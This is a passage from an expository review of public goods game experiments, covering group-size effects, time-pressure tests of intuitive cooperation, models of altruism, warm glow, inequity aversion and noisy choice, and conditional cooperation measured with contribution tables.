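| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 42% |

Olson's theory implies that people in the large groups should give almost nothing, because each gets back only two or four cents per euro. They gave at least a quarter of their money in the first round. Among the four large groups, contributions rose with the value of a unit to the group, but the group of eight gave ten percentage points more than the group of 100 in which a unit was worth the same to the group.

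Weimann and colleagues instead measure how far the return exceeds 1 ÷ *n*, the lowest return at which giving helps the group at all. The larger this gap, they argue, the easier it is to see that everyone gains if everyone gives. The measure orders all five rows of the table correctly, and a second series of experiments supported it. It explains the disagreement over the return less well, since Struwe's doubling of the return widened the gap from 0.15 to 0.55 with no visible effect on contributions.

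Isaac and colleagues found something similar in games of ten rounds. Groups of 40 and 100 gave more than groups of 4 and 10 when the return was 0.30, but group size made no difference when it was 0.75. The large groups gave about as much at 0.30 as at 0.75, though groups of 40 gave less when the return was cut to 0.03, which makes a contributed unit worth only 1.2 to the group. Most of these games ran over several weeks, paid in course credit, and counted anyone who failed to log in as giving nothing. Contributions were at least as high in three games where 40 people played for cash in a single session, so the unusual procedure is unlikely to explain why large groups gave so much.

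Evidence from people who decide only once is thinner. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, gave online workers ten cents each and a return of 0.5 to every group member per unit contributed. The 66 people in groups of 40 gave more than the 62 in groups of four, and the difference was far too large to put down to chance. This is in tension with the idea that people stop responding to further increases in the group's benefit once giving clearly benefits the group. A unit contributed was already worth 2 in total to a group of four, and it was worth 20 to a group of 40, where full cooperation would have turned each person's ten cents into two dollars.

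Barcelo and Capraro also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator paid 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents for the other players to share. This benefit was the same for any group size, and groups of eleven cooperated less than pairs. The two results suggest that the number of people matters less than how the gains change as the group grows.

If the multiplier is fixed instead, the return shrinks as the group grows, which is closer to what Olson had in mind. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports a one-shot experiment with a fixed multiplier. Groups of 20 cooperated less than groups of four, but groups of 40 did not. There is no obvious reason for the effect to appear at 20 and vanish at 40, so it may be partly noise. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* (Capraro and Barcelo, 2015) tested a benefit that grows quickly with the first contributions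 and then more slowly, as it might for a real public good with a natural limit. Middle-sized groups cooperated the most.

Attempts to combine the results of the repeated experiments have done little to settle whether group size affects giving. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 analysis of 27 such experiments estimated that giving increases moderately with group size, but the estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level. Barcelo and Capraro cite her analysis as evidence for an effect, while van den Berg and colleagues cite it as evidence against one.

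### Whether giving is a habit

Outside the laboratory, helping others often benefits the helper, because people meet again and remember who helped them. According to the *social heuristics hypothesis*, people therefore get into the habit of cooperating and carry it into situations where cooperating doesn't benefit them, such as an anonymous game played once. If they stop to think, some of them realise this and keep their money. The hypothesis predicts that people who must decide quickly will give more than people who must wait.

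David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more when they had to decide quickly. In 2017 a group of laboratories repeated one of their experiments and found almost no difference when they counted everyone assigned to decide quickly, including the many who missed the deadline. The original analysis had dropped those who missed it, which can create a difference where none exists, because people who are slow to decide may also be less generous.

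Isler and colleagues ran two further experiments with 3,653 people. They tested the hypothesis against a rival, the *self-control account*, which holds that people's first impulse is selfish and that reflection helps them resist it. Each person decided once. Most had to either decide before a deadline or wait at least ten seconds, while a comparison group in the first experiment had no time limit. About half of all participants played the usual game. The rest played a version in which the group account started full and each person could withdraw up to ten tokens. The choice of payoffs was the same, but people cooperated by holding back instead of giving.

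With a ten-second deadline, rushed participants contributed an average of 6.3 tokens to the group account and those who waited contributed 6.4, which is no real difference. Many people can do a lot of thinking in ten seconds, so Isler and colleagues shortened the deadline to five. Rushed participants then contributed slightly less than those who waited, 6.2 tokens against 6.5, which is the opposite of what the habit explanation predicts. The whole difference came from the withdrawal version, in which participants decide how many tokens to leave in the group account. In the usual game, rushing people did not change the average.

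One result hinted at a habit of contributing. In the usual game with the five-second deadline, 0.8 percent of the rushed participants gave nothing, compared with 4.8 percent of those who waited, perhaps because a few people used the extra time to work out that they could free-ride. But the difference went the other way in the first experiment, where 3.1 percent of the rushed participants and 2.0 percent of the others gave nothing, and Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Even if the effect is real, it involves only about one person in 25.

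People who had to wait took only 28 seconds on average, which hardly allows deep reflection. Marwell and Ames's high-school students had a day or two to decide after an experimenter went through the instructions with them, and they still gave 42 percent. The study had no rushed group for comparison, but the result makes it hard to believe that giving is mostly a reflex that disappears on reflection. Habits from daily life might still influence what people think is right after thinking it over, and experiments with time limits cannot test for that.

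## Models of altruism, fairness and error, tested by varying the return

People who contribute in a one-shot game either care about something besides their own earnings or misjudge the game, and economists have modeled both possibilities. Three models add altruism, warm glow or a dislike of unequal earnings to the player's preferences. A fourth assumes a selfish player who sometimes makes mistakes.

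### Altruism

An altruist values what the other players earn. Suppose that each token another player earns is worth *s* tokens of the altruist's own. Then

satisfaction = own earnings + *s* × (the others' total earnings)

A token in the group account costs the giver 1 − *a* and pays each of the other *n* − 1 players *a*. Giving it is worthwhile when *s* × *a* × (*n* − 1) exceeds 1 − *a*, which means

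*s* > (1 − *a*) ÷ (*a* × (*n* − 1))

With four players, this threshold is 0.5 at a return of 0.4, so only someone willing to lose 50 cents for another person to gain a dollar will contribute. At a return of 0.8 the threshold falls to 0.083, or about 8 cents.

The condition is the same for every token, so an altruist of this kind gives everything or nothing. The others' contributions raise the altruist's satisfaction by the same amount whatever the altruist does, so they do not appear in the condition, and the altruist does not need to guess them.

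The threshold falls as the group grows, if the return stays the same. At a return of 0.5, it is 0.33 in a group of four and 0.026 in a group of 40, which fits Barcelo and Capraro's finding that people in the larger groups gave more. The model is harder to reconcile with Struwe and colleagues' finding that doubling the return left contributions unchanged. Under the model, anyone with a weight between 0.083 and 0.5 should have switched from giving nothing to giving everything, so altruism alone could explain that result only if hardly anyone's weight lies in that range.

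### Warm glow

People may also enjoy giving for its own sake. James Andreoni set out a theory of such donors in 1990 and called their satisfaction warm glow. In the simple version that Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, use, each token given brings the giver *v* tokens' worth of pleasure:

satisfaction = own earnings + *v* × *g*

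A player gives everything if *v* is above 1 − *a*, which is 0.6 at a return of 0.4 and 0.2 at 0.8. A higher return should therefore raise contributions under warm glow, as it does under altruism, so changing only the return cannot separate the two motives. But the warm-glow condition does not depend on how many others benefit or how much each of them gains. If people give more when their gift does more good at the same cost to themselves, warm glow cannot be the whole explanation.

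This version also predicts all-or-nothing giving, but most people split their tokens. The model can allow for splitting if each additional token given brings less pleasure than the last. A player then gives until the pleasure from one more token drops to 1 − *a*.

### Inequity aversion

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that some people dislike earning less than others and, to a lesser degree, dislike earning more:

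satisfaction = own earnings − *e* × (average shortfall behind the others) − *b* × (average lead over the others)

Both averages run over all *n* − 1 other players. Players who are not ahead count as zero in the first, and players who are not behind count as zero in the second. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *e* is at least as large as *b*, and that *b* lies between 0 and 1. In a two-person game, a player who is ahead and has a *b* of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With a *b* of 1, that player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to shrink the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find implausible.

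In a linear public goods game the group account pays everyone the same, so the gap between two players' earnings equals the gap between their contributions. If a player who has given less than everyone else gives one more token, they lose 1 − *a* but reduce their lead over each of the others by one token, which is worth *b* to them. Anyone whose *b* is below 1 − *a* therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do. This cut-off is 0.6 when the return *a* is 0.4, and 0.2 when it is 0.8.

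A player with a larger *b* wants to match the others, not to lead them. If nobody else gives, a token costs this player 1 − *a* and also puts them behind everyone, which costs a further *e*. Universal free-riding is therefore always an equilibrium. Equilibria with positive contributions exist only if free-riders are rare enough. Suppose *k* players free-ride and the rest all give the same amount. A contributor who gives one token less saves 1 − *a* and falls less far behind the free-riders, but moves ahead of the other contributors. The contributor prefers not to cut back if

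*k* ÷ (*n* − 1) < (*a* + *b* − 1) ÷ (*e* + *b*)

The more a contributor dislikes earning less than others (a large *e*), the harder this condition is to meet. When it holds for every contributor, any common contribution from zero to the whole endowment is an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt also prove that universal free-riding is the only equilibrium once *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) exceeds *a* ÷ 2. In a group of four with a return of 0.4, a single free-rider makes the first quantity 0.33 and the second is 0.2, so one selfish player is enough to stop everybody from giving if the others know about them.

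To see how often this would happen, Fehr and Schmidt used offers from a different experiment, the ultimatum game, to estimate how people's aversions vary. In that game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They put *b* at 0.6 for 40 percent of people, 0.25 for 30 percent and zero for 30 percent. At a return of 0.5, a contributor needs a *b* above 0.5, and the chance that four random people all qualify is 0.4 to the fourth power, or 2.56 percent. At a return of 0.8, the first two groups qualify and the chance is about 24 percent.

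The model thus implies that almost everyone gives nothing at a return of 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt checked this against the last rounds of repeated experiments, in which 73 percent of 1,042 participants gave nothing. They chose last rounds because by then participants understand the game and have no later rounds to influence. They acknowledge that the model does not explain how play develops in earlier rounds.

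Fehr and Schmidt's model fits one-shot decisions poorly. Expectations can explain some of the giving, since someone with a large *b* who expects the others to give half will also give about half, a pattern that experimenters have measured directly. But on Fehr and Schmidt's own numbers, only 40 percent of people should behave like this at a return of 0.5. If they all gave 45 percent of their tokens and everyone else gave nothing, the average contribution would be 18 percent of tokens. The model thus predicts that 60 percent of people give nothing, but Isler and colleagues found that at most 5 percent did so in a single decision.

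### Noisy choice

Anderson, Goeree and Holt's model of error starts from the idea that people make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. A player can choose any contribution, but the more a choice earns, the likelier the player is to make it:

chance of giving *g* is proportional to exp(−(1 − *a*) × *g* ÷ *μ*)

Here exp is the exponential function and *μ* measures how error-prone the player is. The endowment and the others' contributions add the same amount to the earnings from every choice, so they drop out of the formula. If *μ* is close to zero, the player almost always gives nothing. If *μ* is very large, the player chooses almost at random and gives about half the endowment on average. In between, small contributions are more likely than large ones, so the average is below half.

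A player with 20 tokens and a *μ* of 10 gives on average about 40 percent of the endowment at a return of 0.4 and 47 percent at a return of 0.8. With a *μ* of 20, the figures are 45 and 48 percent. Noise alone can therefore produce both the usual average and a response to the return too small for Struwe and colleagues to have detected.

This takes a great deal of noise, however. With a *μ* of 20 and a return of 0.4, the player is only 1.8 times as likely to give nothing as to give everything, though giving everything costs 12 of the 20 tokens. People who have just answered a quiz on the payoffs correctly are unlikely to choose so nearly at random. Noise also cannot explain why those who expect more from others give more, or why Isler and colleagues' participants gave an average of 66 percent when nobody hurried them. Anderson and colleagues point out, though, that the same formula describes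 people who choose sensibly but have motives the researcher cannot see, so "error" is a broad label here.

The table compares the models for four players who decide once.

| Model | Who gives at a return of 0.4 | Who gives at a return of 0.8 | More players, same return | Others expected to give more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Anyone with *s* above 0.5 | Anyone with *s* above 0.083 | Giving rises | No effect |
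| Warm glow | Anyone with *v* above 0.6 | Anyone with *v* above 0.2 | No effect | No effect |
| Inequity aversion | Those with *b* above 0.6, if enough others give | Those with *b* above 0.2, if enough others give | Depends on the share of free-riders | Giving rises among those with a large enough *b* |
| Noisy choice | Anyone, but less than half on average | The same, with a slightly higher average | No effect | No effect |

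Anderson and colleagues combined noise and altruism in one model and fitted it to data from Mark Isaac, James Walker and their co-workers. In those games, contributions at a return of 0.3 averaged 6 percent in groups of four, 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of 40. Noise alone predicts no effect of group size and cannot raise average contributions above 50 percent. The fitted altruism weight was 0.067, so a typical person would give up about 7 cents for someone else to gain a dollar. At a return of 0.3, this weight makes full contribution worthwhile in groups of more than about 36.

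When Anderson and colleagues added a warm-glow term, the estimate was negative and statistically insignificant. But their estimates of altruism and warm glow were almost perfectly correlated (−0.98), so it is hard to tell the two apart with these data. The estimated altruism disappeared when the sample included only the games with a return of 0.75, where group size made no difference. The data came from the last five of ten rounds, played mostly in small fixed groups, so they are indirect evidence about people who decide once.

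### Why mistakes look like gifts

A selfish player in the standard game would give nothing, and nobody can give less than that, so any mistake such a player makes looks like generosity. Harbaugh and Krause worried about this in *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments*, because their players were children aged about 6 to 12, who might be more easily confused than adults. In the first round, the children gave an average of 2.1 of their five tokens (42 percent), much like adults.

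Harbaugh and Krause therefore had some of the children also play a simpler game, in which each child alone decided how many tokens to keep and how many to donate. Children who had given more in the first round of the public goods game tended to donate more in this one. This suggests that first-round gifts reflect some taste for giving, because pure confusion about the group account should not carry over to a game without one. Last-round gifts were only weakly linked to donations in the simpler game.

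A more direct remedy is to change the payoffs so that giving is sometimes the selfish choice. Mistakes can then lead people to give too little as well as too much. Palfrey and Prisbrey designed two experiments on this principle.

### Giving each player a different price

*Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1993) reports sessions at the California Institute of Technology. Participants played in groups of four for ten rounds, then moved to a new group, and did this four times. In each round they had either one token or nine. Each token put in the group account paid every member *V* points, and *V* was 3, 6, 10 or 15 depending on the session and stage. Each token a player kept paid that player *r* points, and the computer drew a new *r* between 1 and 20 for each person in every round. Each player knew only their own *r*.

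In the terms of the standard game, the return is *V* ÷ *r*. Each motive puts the dividing line between giving and keeping in a different place:

- A selfish player gives if *r* is below *V*, which makes the return greater than 1.
- A player with warm glow gives if *r* is below *V* + *v*, so the line moves up by a fixed number of points.
- An altruist gives if *r* is below *V* × (1 + 3*s*), because three other people benefit, so the line moves up by a fixed percentage.

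An experimenter can therefore in principle tell warm glow from altruism by changing *V*. The experimenter can also measure noise from the scatter of decisions on the wrong side of a person's cutoff line.

Participants gave 96 percent of the time when giving was the selfish choice, so mistakes and spite were rare. The single cut-off that best described all participants was an *r* of 1.1 times *V*, close to the selfish rule, and it misclassified 12.5 percent of decisions. A statistical model in which the chance of giving falls smoothly as *r* rises implies more generosity. Under that model, an inexperienced player had an even chance of giving at a return of about 0.61, and an experienced player at 0.71.

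Palfrey and Prisbrey also fitted a separate cut-off to each person's ten decisions in a group. The selfish rule fitted best in 56 percent of 256 cases. This somewhat overstates selfishness, because Palfrey and Prisbrey picked the cut-off closest to the selfish rule when several fitted equally well. Still, in 45 percent of cases a person made all ten decisions as a selfish player would, compared with 9 percent in the earlier experiments by Isaac and Walker.

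Palfrey and Prisbrey then ran a session in which everyone faced the same return of 0.3 throughout, as in the usual design. Contributions started high and then fell, as in Isaac and Walker's games. So something about changing private values had made people give less, and the participants were not unusually selfish. Palfrey and Prisbrey suspected that people give to signal goodwill, which is difficult when nobody can tell a gift from a selfish choice. But when they revealed everyone's values, giving did not rise. They could not explain why changing values reduced giving, so it is risky to apply their low estimates of generosity to the standard game.

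Palfrey and Prisbrey's next experiment, reported in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (1996), used 48 economics students in Barcelona. Each student had nine tokens a round, and *V* was first 6 and then 10. Half of the students played with partners and half with strangers. The best-fitting common cut-off was exactly the selfish one. Individual cut-offs were spread almost evenly on both sides of it, and two-thirds were within 3 points of it. Strangers had the same typical cut-off as partners but made more errors.

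Palfrey and Prisbrey concluded that a few altruists and a good deal of random variation account for the apparent generosity in earlier experiments. As a check, they discarded every decision in which giving was the selfish choice, leaving only decisions like those in the standard game. Average contributions were then similar to those in other studies. This shows that noise can create the usual result, at least in repeated games. But the students had all chosen to study economics, and may have been less generous than most people, as the economists in Marwell and Ames's experiments were.

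In the final version of the Caltech study, *Anomalous Behavior in Public Goods Experiments* (1997), Palfrey and Prisbrey tested directly for warm glow and altruism. They found a warm glow that was small on average and differed between people, and they rejected altruism. Anderson and colleagues report that the average warm glow was worth about 2.2 points, or 1.6 among experienced players, so a typical person would give a token if keeping it was worth at most about 2 points more than *V*.

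### Separating the cost to oneself from the benefit to others

Raising the return in a standard game both lowers the cost of giving and increases the benefit to others. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, separated these effects, following an earlier experiment by Carter and others. Players earned 5 cents for each token they kept and 2 or 4 cents for each token they gave, so giving a token cost them 3 cents or 1 cent. Each other group member received between 2 and 12 cents per token given, and groups had two or four members.

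The participants were 32 students at the universities of South Carolina and Virginia. Each received a sheet with ten such combinations and divided 25 tokens in each. They did not learn what anyone else had done, so they could not respond to others or try to influence them. A ten-sided die then determined which decision counted for payment.

The table lists the ten combinations by the altruism weight at which giving becomes worthwhile.

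| Players | Cost of a token to the giver | Gain to each other player | Altruism weight needed | Average share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 cent | 6 cents | 0.06 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 0.08 | 42% |
| 2 | 1 cent | 12 cents | 0.08 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 0.17 | 43% |
| 2 | 1 cent | 6 cents | 0.17 | 47% |
| 4 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 0.17 | 42% |
| 2 | 1 cent | 4 cents | 0.25 | 50% |
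| 2 | 1 cent | 2 cents | 0.50 | 27% |
| 2 | 3 cents | 6 cents | 0.50 | 31% |
| 4 | 3 cents | 2 cents | 0.50 | 20% |

People gave most when a little altruism was enough to justify it and least when it took a lot. The cost of contributing had the strongest effect, but at a given cost, contributions also generally rose with the gain to others. Pure warm-glow givers would ignore that gain. In groups of four with a cost of 3 cents, for example, the average contribution rose from 20 to 42 percent when the gain to each of the other members rose from 2 to 6 cents.

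Goeree and colleagues fitted the noisy-choice model with an altruism term and estimated a weight of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.01. The typical person would give up 10 cents to give someone else a dollar. Replacing altruism with warm glow made the fit worse, and adding warm glow to altruism did not significantly improve it. Individual estimates ranged from about −0.5 to 0.45. Three people gave nothing in any of the ten decisions, and 23 of the other 29 had a positive weight.

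The error parameter was 19 cents, which means that people choose an option that leaves them 19 cents worse off about 37 percent as often as the best one. With this much error and no altruism, the formula gives average contributions of about 22 percent when a token costs 3 cents and 39 percent when it costs 1 cent. The average over the ten combinations is about 33 percent, compared with the 42 percent that participants gave. In this model, altruism explains much of the pattern of contributions across the table but only a modest part of their overall level.

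The simple altruism model also fails to explain why people gave more when one person received the whole benefit than when three people shared the same total. People contributed 31 percent of their tokens when each token cost them 3 cents and paid one person 6 cents, but 20 percent when it paid three people 2 cents each. Goeree and colleagues fit the data better with a model in which concern for others' earnings declines as those earnings grow. This model also predicted average contributions well in a second experiment with 12 students and groups of up to 12, where the simple model overestimated the effect of going from four players to 12.

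Goeree and colleagues also tried Fehr and Schmidt's model. The estimated weight on being behind had the wrong sign, −0.22, meaning participants were pleased when others earned more than they did. That is strong evidence against envy as a motive in this setting, though Goeree and colleagues suggest it may matter more when people bargain over how to divide money.

### Why the estimates disagree

All of these experiments found a lot of noise and, on average, only modest generosity. Their results differ on whether givers care how much their contributions benefit others. Palfrey and Prisbrey found evidence of warm glow but not altruism, and Goeree and colleagues found the reverse.

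Anderson and colleagues argue that the conflict is mostly only apparent. Palfrey and Prisbrey's warm-glow estimate implies that people give when *r* is below *V* + 2.2. With three other players, an altruism weight of 0.067 implies that they give when *r* is below 1.2 × *V*. These two rules make different predictions for only three of the combinations of *r* and *V* in the Caltech experiment. Two of the three are too close to the warm-glow threshold to be of much use, and in the third the choice between giving and keeping made a difference of only 1.65 cents to the player. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which motive is at work.

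Goeree and colleagues' design is better suited to the question because it varied the gain to others up to sixfold while keeping the cost to the giver fixed. But every participant saw all ten combinations on one sheet, and the contrast may have made people respond more. Two of the combinations amount to standard four-person games with returns of 0.4 and 0.8, and average contributions in those were 20 and 42 percent. Struwe and colleagues, whose participants saw only one return, found no difference. The weight of 0.10 may therefore overstate how much the benefit to others matters to someone who faces only one decision.

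Evidence from repeated play supports yet another explanation. In *Motives for Giving*, Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic experiments by looking at how individuals reacted to what others had given. They found support for inequity aversion and little for altruism or warm glow. Their method requires people to learn what others gave, which never happens in a single decision, so their results may not contradict those from one-shot games.

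### Games whose best choice lies in the middle

Moving the best choice away from zero also lets players err in either direction. Keser (1995), in *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, did this by making each additional token in the private account worth less than the one before. A player who keeps everything can then gain by moving some tokens to the group account, up to the point where the next token is worth more in the private account. Contributing up to that point is still a dominant strategy, because the private account does not depend on what others do. Each player had 20 tokens, and the best contribution was seven.

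Over 25 rounds, the average contribution stayed above seven, and in the last five rounds it was 8.9. Keser reasoned that errors in both directions should cancel out, so they could not explain the excess. Anderson and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow. A contribution can be up to 13 tokens above seven but only seven below it, so errors pull the average up towards the midpoint of ten. In their model the average lies between seven and ten, as it did in the experiment.

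In *Reward structures in public good experiments*, Sefton and Steinberg (1996) compared two games in which the best choice lay between giving nothing and giving everything. In one, many combinations of contributions were equilibria, so players had to coordinate, while in the other each player had a single dominant strategy. People gave more than predicted in both games, and Sefton and Steinberg concluded that confusion about the equilibrium and failures to coordinate explain at most a small part of the excess. The comparison isolates the difficulty of working out what others will do. If the best choice was below the midpoint, the kind of errors Anderson and colleagues describe could still have raised the average.

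Games in which the selfish best choice is to contribute more than half of one's tokens give a sharper test of the models. Altruism and warm glow should push contributions above that choice, while errors should pull them down towards the middle. Isaac and Walker ran games with diminishing returns from the group account and equilibrium contributions of 12, 31 or 50 tokens out of 62. Anderson and colleagues report that people gave more than the equilibrium when it was 12, about the equilibrium when it was 31, and less than the equilibrium when it was 50.

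Generosity cannot explain why people gave less than the equilibrium amount. A mix of envious and altruistic participants might, but their effects would have had to cancel almost exactly when the equilibrium was at the midpoint. Errors that pull contributions towards the middle explain all three results. The participants played repeated games in which the best choice depended on what others gave, so the pull may be stronger or weaker in a single decision.

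## Contributions that depend on what others give

Of the four models described so far, only inequity aversion predicts that some people give more when others do. An ordinary one-shot game cannot test this directly, because people choose without knowing what the others give. In Struwe and colleagues' experiments, people who expected more from their group gave more. But an experimenter does not control people's expectations, and someone who has decided to be generous may expect generosity from others for that reason.

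*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) avoided relying on guesses by using a variant of the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967.

### How the strategy method works

The participants were 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played in groups of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, and all of them first answered ten control questions correctly. Each student then made two kinds of decision, with no time limit:

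1. An *unconditional contribution*, which is the usual single choice of how many tokens to give.
2. A *contribution table* with 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution of the other three members, from 0 to 20 tokens. In each row the student wrote how many tokens they would give if the others gave that average.

Students had a reason to take the table seriously because it could affect their earnings. After everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. That member's contribution came from the table, and the other three gave their unconditional contributions.

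Suppose the four unconditional contributions are 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die selects the member who gave 10. The other three gave 6 on average, so if she wrote 5 in the row for 6, she gives 5 tokens instead of 10. The group account then holds 23 tokens and pays each member 9.2. She ends with 24.2, and the members who gave 4, 6 and 8 end with 25.2, 23.2 and 21.2.

The students knew they would play only once, so those who filled in a table with contributions that rise with the others' average could not have been trying to build a reputation.

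### What each motive implies for the table

The table below works through five of the 21 rows.

| Average given by the other three | Earnings from giving nothing | Earnings from matching the average | A selfish player writes | An altruist with a weight of 0.6 writes | An exact matcher writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 23 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 32 | 26 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
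| 15 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 20 | 44 | 32 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In each row, the others' contribution is fixed, and a player earns the most by giving nothing. A selfish player who understands the game therefore writes zero in all 21 rows.

The unconditional contribution is slightly different because it raises the average to which the member with the table responds. Each token contributed costs a selfish player 0.6 tokens, which the player would recover only if that member gave 1.5 tokens more. But one token raises the average of three people by only a third of a token, so the member's entries would have to rise by 4.5 tokens for each one-token increase in the average, whereas an exact matcher's entries rise by one.

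An altruist also writes the same number in every row, because the weight on others' payoffs that makes giving worthwhile, 0.5 at this return, does not depend on what the others give. Someone who gives for the warm glow does the same, for the same reason.

Altruism predicts the same contribution in every row only if the weight the altruist puts on others' earnings stays constant. A player who gives nothing earns 20 tokens in the top row and 44 in the bottom one. Someone who cares less about an extra token as they get richer might give more in the lower rows out of altruism alone. Contributions that rise down the table are therefore evidence against the simple altruism model, but not against every kind of concern for others' earnings.

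### What people write

Of the 44 Zurich students, 22 wrote tables in which their contribution rose with the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call them conditional cooperators. Another 13 wrote zero in every row. Six wrote hump-shaped tables, roughly matching the others up to an average of about 10 tokens and then giving less as the average rose further. One student gave a single token in every row, and two wrote tables with no clear pattern.

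Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only 12 percent of their entries were above it. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequity aversion does not easily explain this pattern, because under the model a player who assumes that the other three give equal amounts should either match them exactly or give nothing.

With 44 participants, the true share of conditional cooperators could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent. Later studies have reduced that uncertainty. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) used the same method with 140 students in Zurich and found similar shares. In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people.

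Thöni and Volk also found that researchers had not always sorted people by the same criteria, so they wrote stricter definitions:

- A *conditional cooperator's* entries rise somewhere and never fall, or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the others' average.
- A *free-rider* writes zero in every row.
- An *unconditional cooperator* writes the same positive number in every row.
- A *triangle cooperator* gives more up to some point and less after it. If a table also meets the definition of conditional cooperation, the person counts as a conditional cooperator only when the last entry is above the average of all their entries.

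Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025), in *Are Poor People Conditionally Cooperative?*, report the pooled shares and compare them with their own results from rural Mozambique.

| Pattern | Zurich, 44 students | Zurich, 140 students | Pooled replications | Mozambique, donations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 50% | 55% | 61% | 16% |
| Free-rider | 30% | 23% | 19% | 1% |
| Hump-shaped or triangle | 14% | 12% | 10% | 12% |
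| Anything else | 7% | 10% | 10% | 72% |

The 61 percent includes some people who barely respond to what others give. Under the new definitions, a person who writes zero in 20 rows and a single token in the last one counts as a conditional cooperator. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, estimate that about a quarter of people match others at or near one for one. Exact matching is the second most common pattern in the tables, after zero in every row.

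Almost all of the pooled data come from laboratory or online experiments in rich countries, mostly with students. Allen and colleagues instead interviewed 1,248 households in Mozambique, gave each 100 meticais (about $1.55), and asked how much they would donate to a local school meals programme if anywhere from zero to seven other households donated. The most common response, from 30 percent, was to give less as more households gave. Another 19 percent gave less up to a point and then more.

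This result is compatible with the laboratory findings because the households faced a different decision. They learned how many others would donate, but not how much, and they gave their answers to an interviewer. The programme also needed money for small purchases such as soap, so a donation may have seemed less necessary once several neighbours had given, whereas in a linear game each token does as much good as the last. Allen and colleagues suggest that both the payoffs and people's preferences may differ from those in earlier studies, but their experiment cannot separate the two.

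### Whether people act on their tables

A contribution table is useful only if it describes how people behave when they make an ordinary choice. In the original experiment, it roughly did. Conditional cooperators gave an average of 8.4 tokens unconditionally, while those who had written only zeros gave 2.0. It is odd that the second group gave anything, but their choices varied widely, so probably a few gave a lot and the rest gave nothing.

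Fischbacher and Gächter ran a more demanding test. Their 140 participants filled in a table and also played ten ordinary rounds, and the computer reshuffled the groups after each round. Half of the sessions started with the table and half ended with it, but the order made no detectable difference to what people wrote. In every round participants also guessed the average contribution of the other three, and earned a small bonus for accuracy. If people follow their tables, someone who guessed 8 and wrote 5 in the row for 8 should give 5.

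If the tables captured people's motives perfectly, contributions would rise one for one with these predictions, and the guesses would add no information. Contributions rose by only 0.24 tokens for each one-token increase in the prediction, and by another 0.67 for each one-token increase in the guess. When Fischbacher and Gächter left out the 10 percent of participants whose tables fitted no pattern, the figures were 0.44 and 0.55. The predictions also worked better in the last five rounds (0.61) than in the first five (0.39).

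Judging by these numbers, people gave an amount between their table entry and an exact match of their guess. Most table entries were below an exact match, so people gave more in the ordinary game than their tables predicted. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some participants gave more to encourage giving in the session as a whole, since they were likely to meet some of the same people again. People who decide only once don't have that motive, so the tables may predict a one-shot choice better than they predicted these rounds. Together, the tables' predictions and people's guesses accounted for only about a third of the variation in contributions.

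The strong correlation between guesses and contributions may also arise partly because people's own contributions influence their guesses. A person who has decided to give 10 tokens may assume that others are like them and so guess 10. This tendency, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, would produce a correlation even if nobody cared what the others gave.

Projection cannot affect the tables, because each row states the others' average. It also cannot fully explain the guesses in the ten rounds, because participants raised their next guess by about 0.4 tokens for each extra token that the other members of their last group had given on average, and they had no control over that amount. But a person who decides only once has no earlier round to learn from. They have to guess from general experience and their own inclinations, so projection is likely to be strongest in this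 case.

### Why the tables rise

People can write identical rising tables for different reasons. One person may want to return a kindness (reciprocity). Another may want to do what people around them do, whatever anyone earns (conformity). A third may mistakenly think that the contribution that earns them the most depends on what the others give. A fourth may see 21 different numbers on the page and infer that the experimenter expects 21 different answers.

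Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure these causes by removing them one at a time. Participants played in groups of four, with ten tokens each and a high return of 0.75. The 191 participants, mostly economics or business students in Prague, each filled in four tables in varying order. The tables used the same payoff formula and differed only in where the others' contributions came from and what the rows meant.

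| Where the others' contributions came from | What each row referred to | Rise in giving per extra token in the row | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own unconditional choices | The others' average | 0.495 | 58% |
| Choices of three people outside the group | The others' average | 0.492 | 56% |
| Random numbers from a computer | The others' average | 0.440 | 53% |
| Random numbers from a computer | The average of three unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | 41% |

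When outsiders set the other group members' contributions, those members have done nothing kind to repay, yet giving rose almost as steeply as before. Reciprocity therefore explains about 0.5 percent of the slope in the standard version. Replacing people's choices with random numbers removes any behaviour to conform to. Conformity accounts for another 10 percent of the slope, though the drop is only marginally significant. Subjects in that version may still dislike unequal earnings. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute 24 percent of the slope to this dislike, based on the difference between the last two rows.

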